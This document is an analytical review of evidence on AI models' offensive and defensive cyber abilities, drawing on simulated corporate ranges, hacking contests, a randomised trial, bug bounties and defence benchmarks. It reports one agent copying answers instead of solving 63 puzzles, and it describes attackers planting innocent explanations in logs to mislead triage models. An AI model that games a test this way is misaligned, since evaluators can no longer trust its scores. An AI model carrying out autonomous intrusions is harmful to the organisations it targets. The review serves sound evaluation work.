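The simulated company, Zero Energy, is small, runs everything on its own premises and has no real users. AISI points out that most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins and security, and it is unclear whether a model that can take over Zero Energy could also take over those. In other ways Zero Energy is harder to attack than a typical company, because it has none of the forgotten servers and outdated software that build up and give intruders easy ways in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology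 officer, thinks it may be more secure than many live networks.

The models only had to recover one scrambled password. A criminal would also have to work out which files are valuable and copy them out, or do enough damage to extort money. This difference seems minor for theft, because someone with administrator control over the research domain could open almost anything in it. It matters more for sabotage and for staying in the network for a long time.

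The lack of active defenders is the most serious limit. Security software ran on the machines, but nobody read its alerts, and no person or AI system could cut off an infected machine or reset a stolen password. Haigh says such attacks would be detectable, but that helps only if defenders react in time, so the attacker's speed matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. A 42.6-hour run would go unnoticed about 1% of the time, a 15.4-hour run about 20% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run about 57% of the time.

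So the threefold fall in median time between the two Astra models could matter a great deal against a defended network, even though both solved every completed run on an undefended one. The example assumes that working faster doesn't make an intruder easier to notice, and that the defenders stay equally good at noticing throughout the attack. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human adviser could have improved the results, and AISI thinks the models' unfamiliar behaviour is a sign of abilities beyond those it measured. The claim is reasonable for the models' skill on networks like Zero Energy, but success was already at 100%, so any improvement would have to be in faster and cheaper runs or success on harder networks. The findings don't set a minimum for how often the models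 would succeed in a company with cloud logins, Credential Guard and a night shift watching for alerts, where they might well do worse than in the test.

AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse this kind of work. That was the right choice for measuring skill, but it means an ordinary customer couldn't simply repeat the attack.

Haigh takes a position between these two. He calls the result a significant step up, but says it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and provides no evidence about whether it can evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. That's plausible, because many companies have weaker protections than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring their networks overnight. The NCSC expects open-weight models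 to catch up with Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

### Ranges with decoys and a simulated defender

At least one group has tested models on networks with some defenses. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight ranges at Fudan University and published them for other researchers to use. Of the 156 internal machines in the ranges, only 43 lie on a route to the goal, and the other 113 are decoys that can waste a lot of an attacker's time.

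Some of the ranges run antivirus software. Others restart machines during the attack, so an intruder who hasn't prepared a way back in loses access. In a few, an AI agent acts as the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The agent is a simple stand-in for a security team, but The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy had no such defender.

GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex tool, did best of the six models, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks when given only the address of the entry point. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, a figure that excludes 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 about specific weaknesses in the network, its score rose to 46.3%. That help should have left little to discover, so more than half of GPT-5.5's difficulty must have come from carrying out the attack or connecting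 its stages.

The results also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks per try, but 43.9% in at least one of three tries. In one attempt it failed to break into a server with a ready-made tool, while in another it wrote its own exploit for the same server and got in. Results varied between ranges too, with the best models taking over nearly everything in some and never getting past the entry point in others.

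Many failures came from poor judgement about where to look. The models spent much of their effort on machines with no weakness. In one range, the route ran through the company's internal wiki, which contained a password for the system that stored its source code. The models broke into the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly enough to find the password, whereas a person would probably have started reading the wiki once inside. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of testing, failed there too.

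When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the models could alter the file and quickly get back in. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, fake services that exist only to reveal intruders, and their activity left warnings in the logs, so a real security team would have had several chances to catch them.

These results are hard to compare with those from Zero Energy because the two tests differ in almost every way. Liu and colleagues tested models from about the middle of 2026 and stopped each attempt after two hours or 500 steps. Under that time limit, all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy would have counted as failures. Liu and colleagues' ranges also leave out attacks on Windows domains, which make up most of Zero Energy. The low scores therefore don't contradict Astra's perfect ones, and some of the failures may already be out of date.

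The noise the models made is more likely to remain a problem. Being quiet helps a model only if someone is there to catch it, so better problem-solving alone needn't make models quieter. The little evidence on newer models (Irregular's evasion exercises, on which Astra scored about the same as Sol) shows no improvement. Liu and colleagues varied how many hints the models got but not how strong the defences were, so their results can't show how much the simulated defender lowered the scores. Testing the same model on the same network with and without a competent defender would help measure this. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had security software on its machines but lacked both of these defences.

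### From office networks to industrial equipment

Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates ordinary office and research computers. Cooling Tower is more relevant to industrial systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so its ability to attack industrial equipment remained untested. The later version got through that part and finished the whole range in three of ten attempts. This suggests that weak skill at attacking office networks was at least part of the obstacle, and that a model that gets past those networks can sometimes complete the industrial stages too.

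Three completions are limited evidence, and AISI doesn't report where the other seven attempts stopped. The range is a single simulated system with no defenders, whereas real plants differ greatly in their equipment and the physical processes they control.

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests what models know, using multiple-choice questions like those in professional certification exams. It sets the human standard at 80%, a typical pass mark. The best models passed on general networking, and many also passed on the basic concepts of industrial security. On ISA/IEC 62443, a formal set of standards for securing industrial systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

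Keppler and colleagues conclude that models lack the detailed knowledge needed in industrial settings where safety is at stake. But their results only partly support a divide between office and industrial systems. The models scored lowest on questions about configuring Fortinet's security products, which are mostly ordinary office equipment. No model scored above 62.4% on these questions. The models seem to have struggled with specialised details of any kind, especially those that rarely appear on the public web.

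An agent that can read a manual could look up many of those details, and the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so today's systems would presumably do better. If a manufacturer has never published how its equipment communicates, a model would have to work it out from compiled software or recorded traffic, which Astra has done well on other kinds of program.

Industrial systems are easier to attack than office networks in one respect. Older equipment often goes without updates and may not support modern security controls, as Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. An intruder who reaches the control network may face weaker defenses there than in the office network. The hard part could then be getting from the office network to the control network, which takes the same skills as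 moving between Zero Energy's three domains.

In another respect they are much harder, because nobody can experiment on them freely. Astra solved Zero Energy by trial and error. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes systems that run continuously, allow little time for testing and depend on exact timing for their safety. A wrong guess about a Windows server usually produces an error message, but a wrong command to a pump may trip a safety cut-out or bring an engineer to look at it. An attacker could practise on a copy of the equipment, as the criminals did with the gateway, but a copy of one controller doesn't reproduce the plant around it.

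Office-network skills would therefore help an AI at the water company more with some goals than with others. If nobody stopped it on the way, it could disable the engineers' workstations with little more than the skills Astra has shown. To change the treatment process precisely without alerting the operators, it would need knowledge of that particular plant, and no published range has tested a model on anything so specific.

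## Competitions and trials that compare AI with people

A model's score on a test such as ExploitGym doesn't show whether it is better than the best human researchers, because those researchers haven't tried the same flaws under the same time limit. Expert timings like METR's allow only a partial comparison, since they leave out failed attempts. In a competition, people and AI work on the same problems under the same time limit, and the results include everyone's failures.

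Organisers usually write new problems for each contest, so models can't have learned the answers. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a study called CTFusion, in which AI agents solved an average of 14.4% of a collection of published puzzles but only 6.3% of the unreleased ones in five live contests. The live puzzles may have been harder, but one agent that was allowed to search the web while working on the published set also copied a flag directly in 63 cases.

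An "AI team" can be an AI that works alone once started, or a group of specialists who direct AI agents and correct their mistakes. The human opponents may also be using AI. A ranking is hard to interpret without knowing which of these took part.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven computer systems competed without human help. For nearly ten hours, each system had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, attack its rivals' copies and repair its own. A system could lose points if its repair blocked an attack but broke the program, so it couldn't win by switching off everything suspicious.

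The winner, Mayhem, earned its developer, ForAllSecure, $2 million. Mayhem then lost to human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city. Carnegie Mellon University says its team, PPP, won that contest in 2016.

Mayhem competed on its own against some of the world's best hackers and lost. It was a narrow system that combined older methods of program analysis and had no language model, so its defeat is a baseline for measuring progress but little evidence about today's systems.

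### Claude's results in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests during the first half of 2025. Claude did much of the work alone, although a researcher passed it some of the PicoCTF puzzles by hand. Anthropic reports these results:

| Contest | Opponents | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | 10,460 teams, in a contest aimed at secondary schools | 297th |
| AI vs Human | 161 teams, including 8 AI teams | 30th |
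| Airbnb's contest | About 180 teams from technology companies | 39th |
| Student defence contest, qualifier | 28 teams | 10th |
| Student defence contest, regional final | 9 teams | 6th |
| PlaidCTF | Expert teams | Solved nothing |
| DEF CON qualifier | Expert teams | Solved nothing |

Claude's rank in Airbnb's contest depended heavily on when it was measured. Claude solved 13 of the 30 problems in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. In the AI vs Human contest, it was as fast as the leading human team for about the first 17 minutes. So by 2025, AI could already match skilled people for speed on the problems it could solve.

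Claude's failures were sometimes unlike a person's. One server in the regional defence contest showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. This text filled Claude's working memory, and each time Claude started again, it forgot that it had been trying to log in.

### NeuroGrid

The largest comparison was NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine fields. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the AI teams, so the contest did not test AI alone.

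On average, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams'. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top quarter of each group, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32, and three of the four it missed were not solved by any AI team.

The 3.2 is high partly because of how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, it divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' and then averaged those ratios. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and 6% and 1% solve another. The ratios are two and six, which average four, although the AI teams' combined rate is only 2.2 times as high. Challenges that hardly anyone solves can therefore raise the average a lot. In addition, many of the human teams were casual entrants, since more than half solved nothing. Among teams that solved at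 least one challenge, AI teams completed 27% of the challenges and human teams completed 16%.

The comparison between the top teams also has problems, since the top 5% of the AI group is only six teams, against 48 human ones. The best human team still beat every AI team that entered, scoring 36 against the best AI team's 32. But the best of 958 teams would probably beat the best of 120 even if both groups were equally skilled, so this doesn't show that human teams were generally better at the hardest problems.

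The AI teams' lead varied widely between fields:

| Field | AI teams' solve rate compared with human teams' |
|---|---|
| Secure coding | 5.15 times |
| AI, blockchain | 4 to 5 times |
| Reverse engineering | 2.17 times |
| Coding | 2.09 times |
| Forensics | 1.68 times |

Hack The Box says that elite human and AI teams were nearly equal at coding and reverse engineering, citing figures of 2.09 and 2.17. These figures more likely describe teams of all levels, because a twofold lead isn't near equality and both numbers are higher than the elite average of 1.69. With 36 challenges in nine fields, each figure comes from only about four challenges on average, so one unusual problem could change the order.

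AI's smallest lead over people in NeuroGrid was in forensics, yet forensics was one of the two kinds of puzzle on which Alias Robotics's system, CAI, beat people's times by the widest margin. Those times were doubtful, but the two results could both be true, because a system can be very fast at the forensics problems it can solve and still be only slightly more likely than people to solve a new one.

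The AI teams' lead also varied with difficulty, rising from 2.4 times on the easiest challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then falling to 2.97 on hard ones. Among the top 5%, AI teams solved challenges about four times as fast as human teams. Across the whole field, AI teams were 43% faster by Hack The Box's medians, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. A few very slow solutions may explain the difference, since they can raise an average without moving the median.

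### How Alias Robotics came first

Hack The Box evidently ranked AI teams separately from human teams at NeuroGrid, and Alias Robotics won the AI ranking. This would explain how CAI ranked first with 41 of 45 flags, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report, even though a human team had a perfect score. Another entrant, 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes the event as a contest for AI teams only, with 45 flags spread over the 36 challenges. The scores also fit, because if each of CAI's four missing flags belonged to a different challenge, it completed 32 of the 36, which is the score Hack The Box gives for the best AI team.

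CAI was therefore the best of the AI entrants, but it finished behind at least one human team. 0ca's agent came fifth, with 38 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but launched the agents, noticed when they stopped and encouraged them to try something new. A specialist could have given much more help, and other AI teams may have had more.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also list a "peak" of 22nd place among 8,129 teams for the company's CAI at Cyber Apocalypse, a 2025 Hack The Box contest. But Shapira reports that CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges and ranked 859th. It presumably reached 22nd early and then fell back, as Claude did in Airbnb's contest.

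NeuroGrid took place five months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and ten months before GPT-6 Astra. Its evidence that AI was weaker at the top level is therefore out of date, and nobody has published a repeat with the newest models.

### RAND's trial and the later retest

Contests can't easily show how much AI helps a person, because the teams that choose to use it may differ from the others. A randomised trial avoids this problem by deciding at random who gets the AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which the research institute RAND ran at AISI's request between September 2025 and January 2026.

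The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were leading specialists. They attempted three complete attack chains, which involved networks, operating systems and finding flaws. Half could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

In most comparisons, the AI group's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, so AI may have helped them mainly by getting them started.

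The chatbots may still have helped, despite these results. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 40% finished without AI and 58% with it. The margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 21 points either way, so a fairly large real benefit could fail to reach statistical significance. Half of the people with AI also had requests refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests, which slowed them down.

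In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands on a computer, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 as the models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. Participants in the trial had been given up to eight hours. The researchers wrote simple instructions with no real security knowledge in them and stepped in only when a process got stuck, so this was close to AI working alone.

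The models were newer than those in the trial, and they were working as agents. In the trial, a person had to ask the chatbot a question, understand the answer, type the commands and describe what happened, and a novice could go wrong at any stage. Claude Code runs the commands itself and sees the error messages. RAND changed both the models and the way they were used, so its results can't show which mattered more. Running the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would help separate the two effects.

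The retest had no recruited participants, control group or random assignment, so it wasn't a second trial. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, but they infer it from researchers' use of the tool, and a novice might not recognise a stuck process. One model also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

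Even so, the agents did in an hour what people using the previous year's chatbots almost never managed in eight hours. This is good evidence that AI working nearly alone had overtaken novices and moderately technical people on this kind of task. It doesn't show how the agents compare with specialists, who might also have finished quickly. Opus 4.6 also wasn't the strongest model that month, since Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 never did.

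### AI alone in the contests of 2026

In 2026, an AI system entered by Veria Labs finished first of 688 teams at BSidesSF, a large contest. It solved all 52 puzzles by running several models on each one at once, while a coordinator passed useful discoveries between them. Shapira notes that 16 teams, including Veria Labs, had the same maximum score. Only the tiebreak separated them, so such a contest has become too easy to show who is best.

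AI working mostly alone did worse in April at the final of a national American contest in which students defend a network against professional attackers. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 Claude agents against ten teams of eight students, and the agents finished seventh of the 11 teams, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

The conditions weren't quite equal, because two of the professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the Claude team while their colleagues attacked the students. Both men relied heavily on AI. While Cowen was out buying lunch, an agent found a default password, used it to break into a machine and shared it with the other agents. But they gave the agents narrow tasks and watched for errors. Another attacker's agent installed malicious software on the attacker's own computer to see what it would do.

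The clearest test of AI alone against strong opponents in 2026 was Codegate, held in Seoul in July. An autonomous "AI Hacker", developed by the university KAIST and the organisers, entered as a guest (The Korea Times, *Mind against machine*, 2026). It worked on the same problems as the human teams in a 24-hour final (정, *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*). It stood seventh on the first day (김, *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, 2026) and finished 18th (유, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 2026).

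Eighteenth place was near the bottom of the 20-team final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*), but the qualifying round had 3,333 participants, so the system still placed far above the typical entrant. The human teams also used AI, and 유 reports that skill in combining several AI models decided who won. Codegate therefore showed that this system, working alone, was weaker than most expert teams with AI. It doesn't show how those experts would have done without AI.

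### People directing AI at DEF CON and elsewhere

In 2016 DEF CON compared a machine with human experts, but by 2026 its main contest could no longer provide such a clear comparison. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers penalised teams for solving problems with AI alone in the May qualifier, which cut 686 teams to 12, but allowed unlimited use of AI in the August final. No ranking has appeared for an AI competing alone in that final, and the human teams' places reflect an unknown mixture of their own work and AI's.

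Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (April 2026) says that AI alone couldn't solve most DEF CON-level challenges. At the 2025 contest, AI gave major help with two challenges and little with the rest. A challenge is worth fewer points as more teams solve it, so the ones that AI can't solve tend to decide the winner. A top human team could therefore keep winning even if AI solved most of the challenges.

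At a smaller DEF CON car-hacking contest in August, researchers from the Korean company AUTOCRYPT placed first of 83 teams and solved every problem in half of the 50 hours allowed. The company says they ran several AI agents at once, reviewed their findings and chose what to do next (AUTOCRYPT, 2026). It sells AI-assisted security services, so it has an interest in praising the results of combining AI with human experts. Still, the problems involved circuit boards and real vehicles, so the result is useful evidence that AI can help specialists outside ordinary office systems.

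In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had designated AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. This doesn't prove that the agents caused the high rankings, because good teams may adopt new tools sooner. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025, but the challenges had also changed.

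At Pwn2Own, researchers win prizes for demonstrating zero-days in widely used products, which is closer to professional work than any puzzle contest. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants at the May 2026 event demonstrated 47 zero-days in all, and that the research team DEVCORE won with 50.5 points, twice as many as the runner-up. Teams earn points for a working exploit regardless of how they found the flaw, so the scores can't separate human skill from AI assistance. There is no known result for an AI competing there alone.

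HFCTF, a small Canadian contest, set the same challenges for everyone but ranked people who use AI separately from people who don't, which could restore a human baseline. Twice as many players chose the No-AI ranking, according to *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* by dax (2026), who leads the organising team. The organisers have to police the No-AI rule. Players also choose which ranking to join, so differences between the two would partly reflect who joined each one. A contest for the world's best teams run this way would still be more informative than the mixed rankings.

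### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders who report flaws that nobody has planted in its systems, and each entrant competes with everyone else who is looking. HackerOne, which runs such programmes, ranks the people who report flaws through it. An AI tool from the company XBOW was the first non-human to top HackerOne's US ranking, with 285 reported flaws, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits the tool's success to checking each finding with conventional programs, because a language model's claim to have found a flaw isn't reliable.

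Open-weight models have since done well too. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, describes a three-month HackerOne contest in the summer of 2026, with targets that included banks, airlines and government agencies. According to the summary published with the article, the security company Tenzai won using models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In a separate announcement, Tenzai calls its system autonomous and says it outperformed more than 99% of human participants on six capture-the-flag platforms, but it's not clear how much the company's staff directed its HackerOne entry.

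Bug bounty rankings are good evidence that AI can find flaws in live systems that people want fixed. They are weaker evidence that AI beats the best specialists, because entrants don't have to spend equal time on equal targets. Over three months, a company can run hundreds of copies of an agent day and night across every system in a programme. A specialist who spends those months on one very difficult flaw may rank far below the agent. Many of the best specialists also don't enter.

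The software and people around the model probably contributed a lot to Tenzai's win. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work that AISI had tested, and AISI found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. If Tenzai used GLM-5.2 or an older model, it beat rivals who could have been using considerably stronger closed models.

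## Tests of defensive work

Most tests of attack end when the attacker gets something, such as a hidden string or an administrator's password. When a defender succeeds, often nothing visible happens. If a water company has a quiet month, its analysts may have kept intruders out, nobody may have attacked, or an intruder may be inside unnoticed. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they know which attacks took place, so almost all tests of defence use simulated networks or recorded attacks.

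False alarms also take up defenders' time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a technology company whose systems record 415,040 events a day. A detector that misjudged one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 415 false alarms a day, far more than a small team could investigate. Canale therefore scores a detector by the share of attacks it finds while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. A detector that matched events against simple known-bad patterns found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% even with a looser limit of 100 a day.

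A wrong response can do more damage than an intruder. If the water company cut off its engineers' workstations because of a false alarm, nobody could use them to adjust the pumps. Breaking something by accident is a worse failure for a defending AI, which is supposed to prevent outages, than for an attacking AI, which may lose its access.

### Detecting and investigating intrusions

Detection is hardest when there is no alert to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged an average of 3.8% of those events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic. Opus 4.6 did so for five of the 13 tactics, and the other models did so for none.

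MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives Opus 4.6 a much higher average of 46% on the same benchmark. The two figures may average different things. If a few tactics produce most of the events, a model could do fairly well on the typical tactic and still miss nearly every event. Kumar, who co-wrote the paper and runs the security company Simbian, told MSSP Alert that defence is harder than attack, but the benchmark can't support that comparison because it has no attack tasks.

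Models do much better when an alert tells them where to start. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) hid 74 kinds of attack in the records of simulated companies. GPT-5.5 received a short alert, such as a warning about one employee's email, and had to work out the rest. It came across 89–97% of the attack events, depending on which of five ways the work was organised. In its reports, it named 82–88% of the internet and email addresses connected with the attack, but 28–39% of the addresses it named were unrelated to it. A company that blocked every address in such a report would probably cut off some legitimate users.

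Tripling the misleading but harmless activity barely changed these results, so noise alone doesn't explain the errors. The agents did worst when no single event looked wrong. In one scenario, an employee who was about to resign downloaded files with a valid password, and the agents reached only 52–72% of the expected conclusions. Catching this requires knowing how much that employee normally downloads. Amouyal and colleagues haven't finished their comparison with human investigators, who may also find such cases difficult.

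Analysts spend much of their day on triage, deciding which alerts to dismiss and which to pass on. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on triage of 1,247 alerts. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and the model dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts from real attacks with every one.

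The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Its decisions got worse when it checked its own work, and one form of self-checking corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a scaffold called AIDA, in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, a third agent judges the dispute, and dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence. With the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. This is a large improvement, but most of the attack alerts were easy to pick out. Of the 225, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any of the harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules and dismissing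 the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying the model's mistakes on the same alerts, so it needs a test on new ones.

Canale found a similar weakness in triage. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but it also removed 31–44% of the attacks. It removed more of the attacks when attackers wrote innocent explanations into parts of the logs they controlled. Canale's final system therefore limits what the model can decide. Fixed rules send the most worrying alerts directly to people, and Google's Gemini 4 handles some of the others.

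This system found 61% of the attacks while raising 5.8 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge, though it dismissed four in a second set of simulations. The 61% mostly measures the software around the model, since 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 decided. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back during tuning.

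No well-known published trial has tested AI analysts in a live government network. The nearest evidence comes from 58 days of login records from the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a real exercise by hired attackers. Canale ran several detection systems on these records, and they detected the attackers' activity only once while staying within the false-alarm limit. The records contain only one kind of log, so the systems couldn't combine clues from different sources as they had in the simulation.

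Other results are more encouraging. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents and found that newer ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did significantly better than older ones, especially on complex investigations. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turns written reports about attackers into candidate detection rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. But a model can seem to investigate when it's only rewording the alert, so *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 cases based on real incidents, requires concrete evidence that wasn't in the alert.

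### Responding during an attack

The best-known test of automatic response is CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated network from a defence research partnership between governments. Five defending agents each watch part of the network for 500 steps. They can inspect a machine, remove a malicious process, restore a machine from a clean copy, set up a decoy or block traffic. The team loses points when simulated employees can't work or the attacker disrupts a service, so the best possible score is close to zero.

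*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used this simulation to compare a team of language models with a team trained by reinforcement learning, which had practised in the simulator and adjusted its behaviour to improve its score. The language models averaged −2,547 points, about five times worse than the trained team's −493. The trained team also finished about 104 times faster.

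The language model in that comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model even in early 2025. Castro and colleagues chose it as a compromise between score and speed. The more capable o3-mini scored better when they put a single language model into a team with four trained agents. They left the scoring rules out of the instructions to see how a model would defend a realistic network, while the trained team had practised for exactly those rules. Each test had only two games.

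The scoring also explains part of the gap. When the attacker concentrated on disrupting a few machines, the language models scored worse than no defenders. Castro and colleagues argue that the score didn't properly reflect security in this case, because it counts lost service but not how much control the attacker has gained.

No known study has repeated this comparison with newer language models. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a language model to guide the training of a defender, but on the first two CAGE challenges, which have a much smaller network of 13 machines. The fivefold gap therefore applies to GPT-4o-mini with limited instructions and does not measure what language models can do in late 2026.

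*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that the CAGE 4 simulator silently ignores any order given to an agent that is still busy with its last one. The simulator also deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, including the ignored ones, and the published scoring tables don't mention this penalty. For KEEP, the trained system on which Castro and colleagues based their team, the penalty accounts for 41.4% of lost points. It probably explains little of the fivefold gap, however, because the language model whose choices Castro and colleagues examined avoided restoring machines.

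Luck also affects scores. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points in average score over the same 100 games, while the top two entries on the official ranking are only 4.65 points apart. The gap of about 2,000 points between Castro's teams is far too large to be due to luck, but many smaller claimed improvements could be.

Rice and colleagues also changed the attacker. Their version can take the same actions as the standard one, but it gains control of machines sooner and spends more of its time disrupting services. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116. A trained defender can evidently do well against one attacker and very badly against another that uses the same actions differently. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained this way that responds to attacks on a real company's network.

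The most realistic test of response so far is the student defence contest in April, in which the Claude agents came seventh of 11 teams. It was a single contest, but it is much better evidence about recent models than any CAGE 4 result.

### Whether a defender keeps its skill in a different network

Companies record the same event in different ways, so an agent that does well in one network may fail to recognise the same attack in another. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, propose a way to measure this. They describe any test of a defender as five parts:

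- the attack
- the environment, meaning the machines and software under attack
- the observations, meaning the logs that this environment produces
- the agent
- the rules that the agent must follow

ARENA keeps the attack and the rules the same while changing the environment and its logs. It scores the agent separately on detecting the attack, identifying the program or machine responsible (which Barbieri and colleagues call grounding), the effort used and following the rules. For each measure, it subtracts the agent's score in the first environment from its score in the second. If an agent identifies the source of every malicious event in the first environment but only 60% in the second, its change in grounding is 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40.

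ARENA also records why an agent failed. The agent may have written its report in the wrong format, named a machine without support from the logs, used too many queries or broken a rule. One rule is not to cut off an important server before collecting evidence from it.

So far, Barbieri and colleagues have measured only the effect of changing the log format. They wrote one simulated ransomware attack with 11 events, five of them malicious, and presented it in three formats. The third format, osquery, puts the details of a program and of its internet connection in separate rows that share an identification number.

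A simple agent with fixed rules detected all five malicious events in every format, but in osquery it couldn't tell which program was responsible for two of them, which accounts for the change of −0.40. A second agent, which matched up the rows, identified the program in both cases. The first agent couldn't have told the water company which program to stop, yet a test that counted only detections would have given both agents the same score.

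Barbieri and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, which found all five malicious events in the first two formats but only one in osquery, where it exceeded its effort limit. This was a single optional run on five events, so such a large drop may not be typical, and Opus 4.8 might do much better with a larger limit or different instructions. The researchers have designed a trial on mobile-phone network equipment but haven't run it. ARENA is promising, but it has produced very few results, and none come from moving a defender between two working networks.

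### Writing correct patches

A patch is easier to test than an investigation, because the tester can repeat the attack and see whether it still works. The largest test so far was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to its 2016 contest. In the final, which Team Atlanta won in August 2025, seven autonomous systems searched widely used open-source software for planted flaws and tried to repair them. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

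These totals combine all seven systems, so no single one did as well. The systems also used older methods of program analysis alongside language models, which makes the models' own contribution hard to separate. The contest took place more than a year ago, and models have since become much better at understanding code, so the results are probably well below what a similar system could do today.

A test of a patch needs to check that the program still works as well as that the attack fails, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to remove the feature that contains the flaw. If an agent patches ten flaws and the attack then fails on nine, but three of those nine patches stop the program from working, the agent has fixed six flaws and caused three outages.

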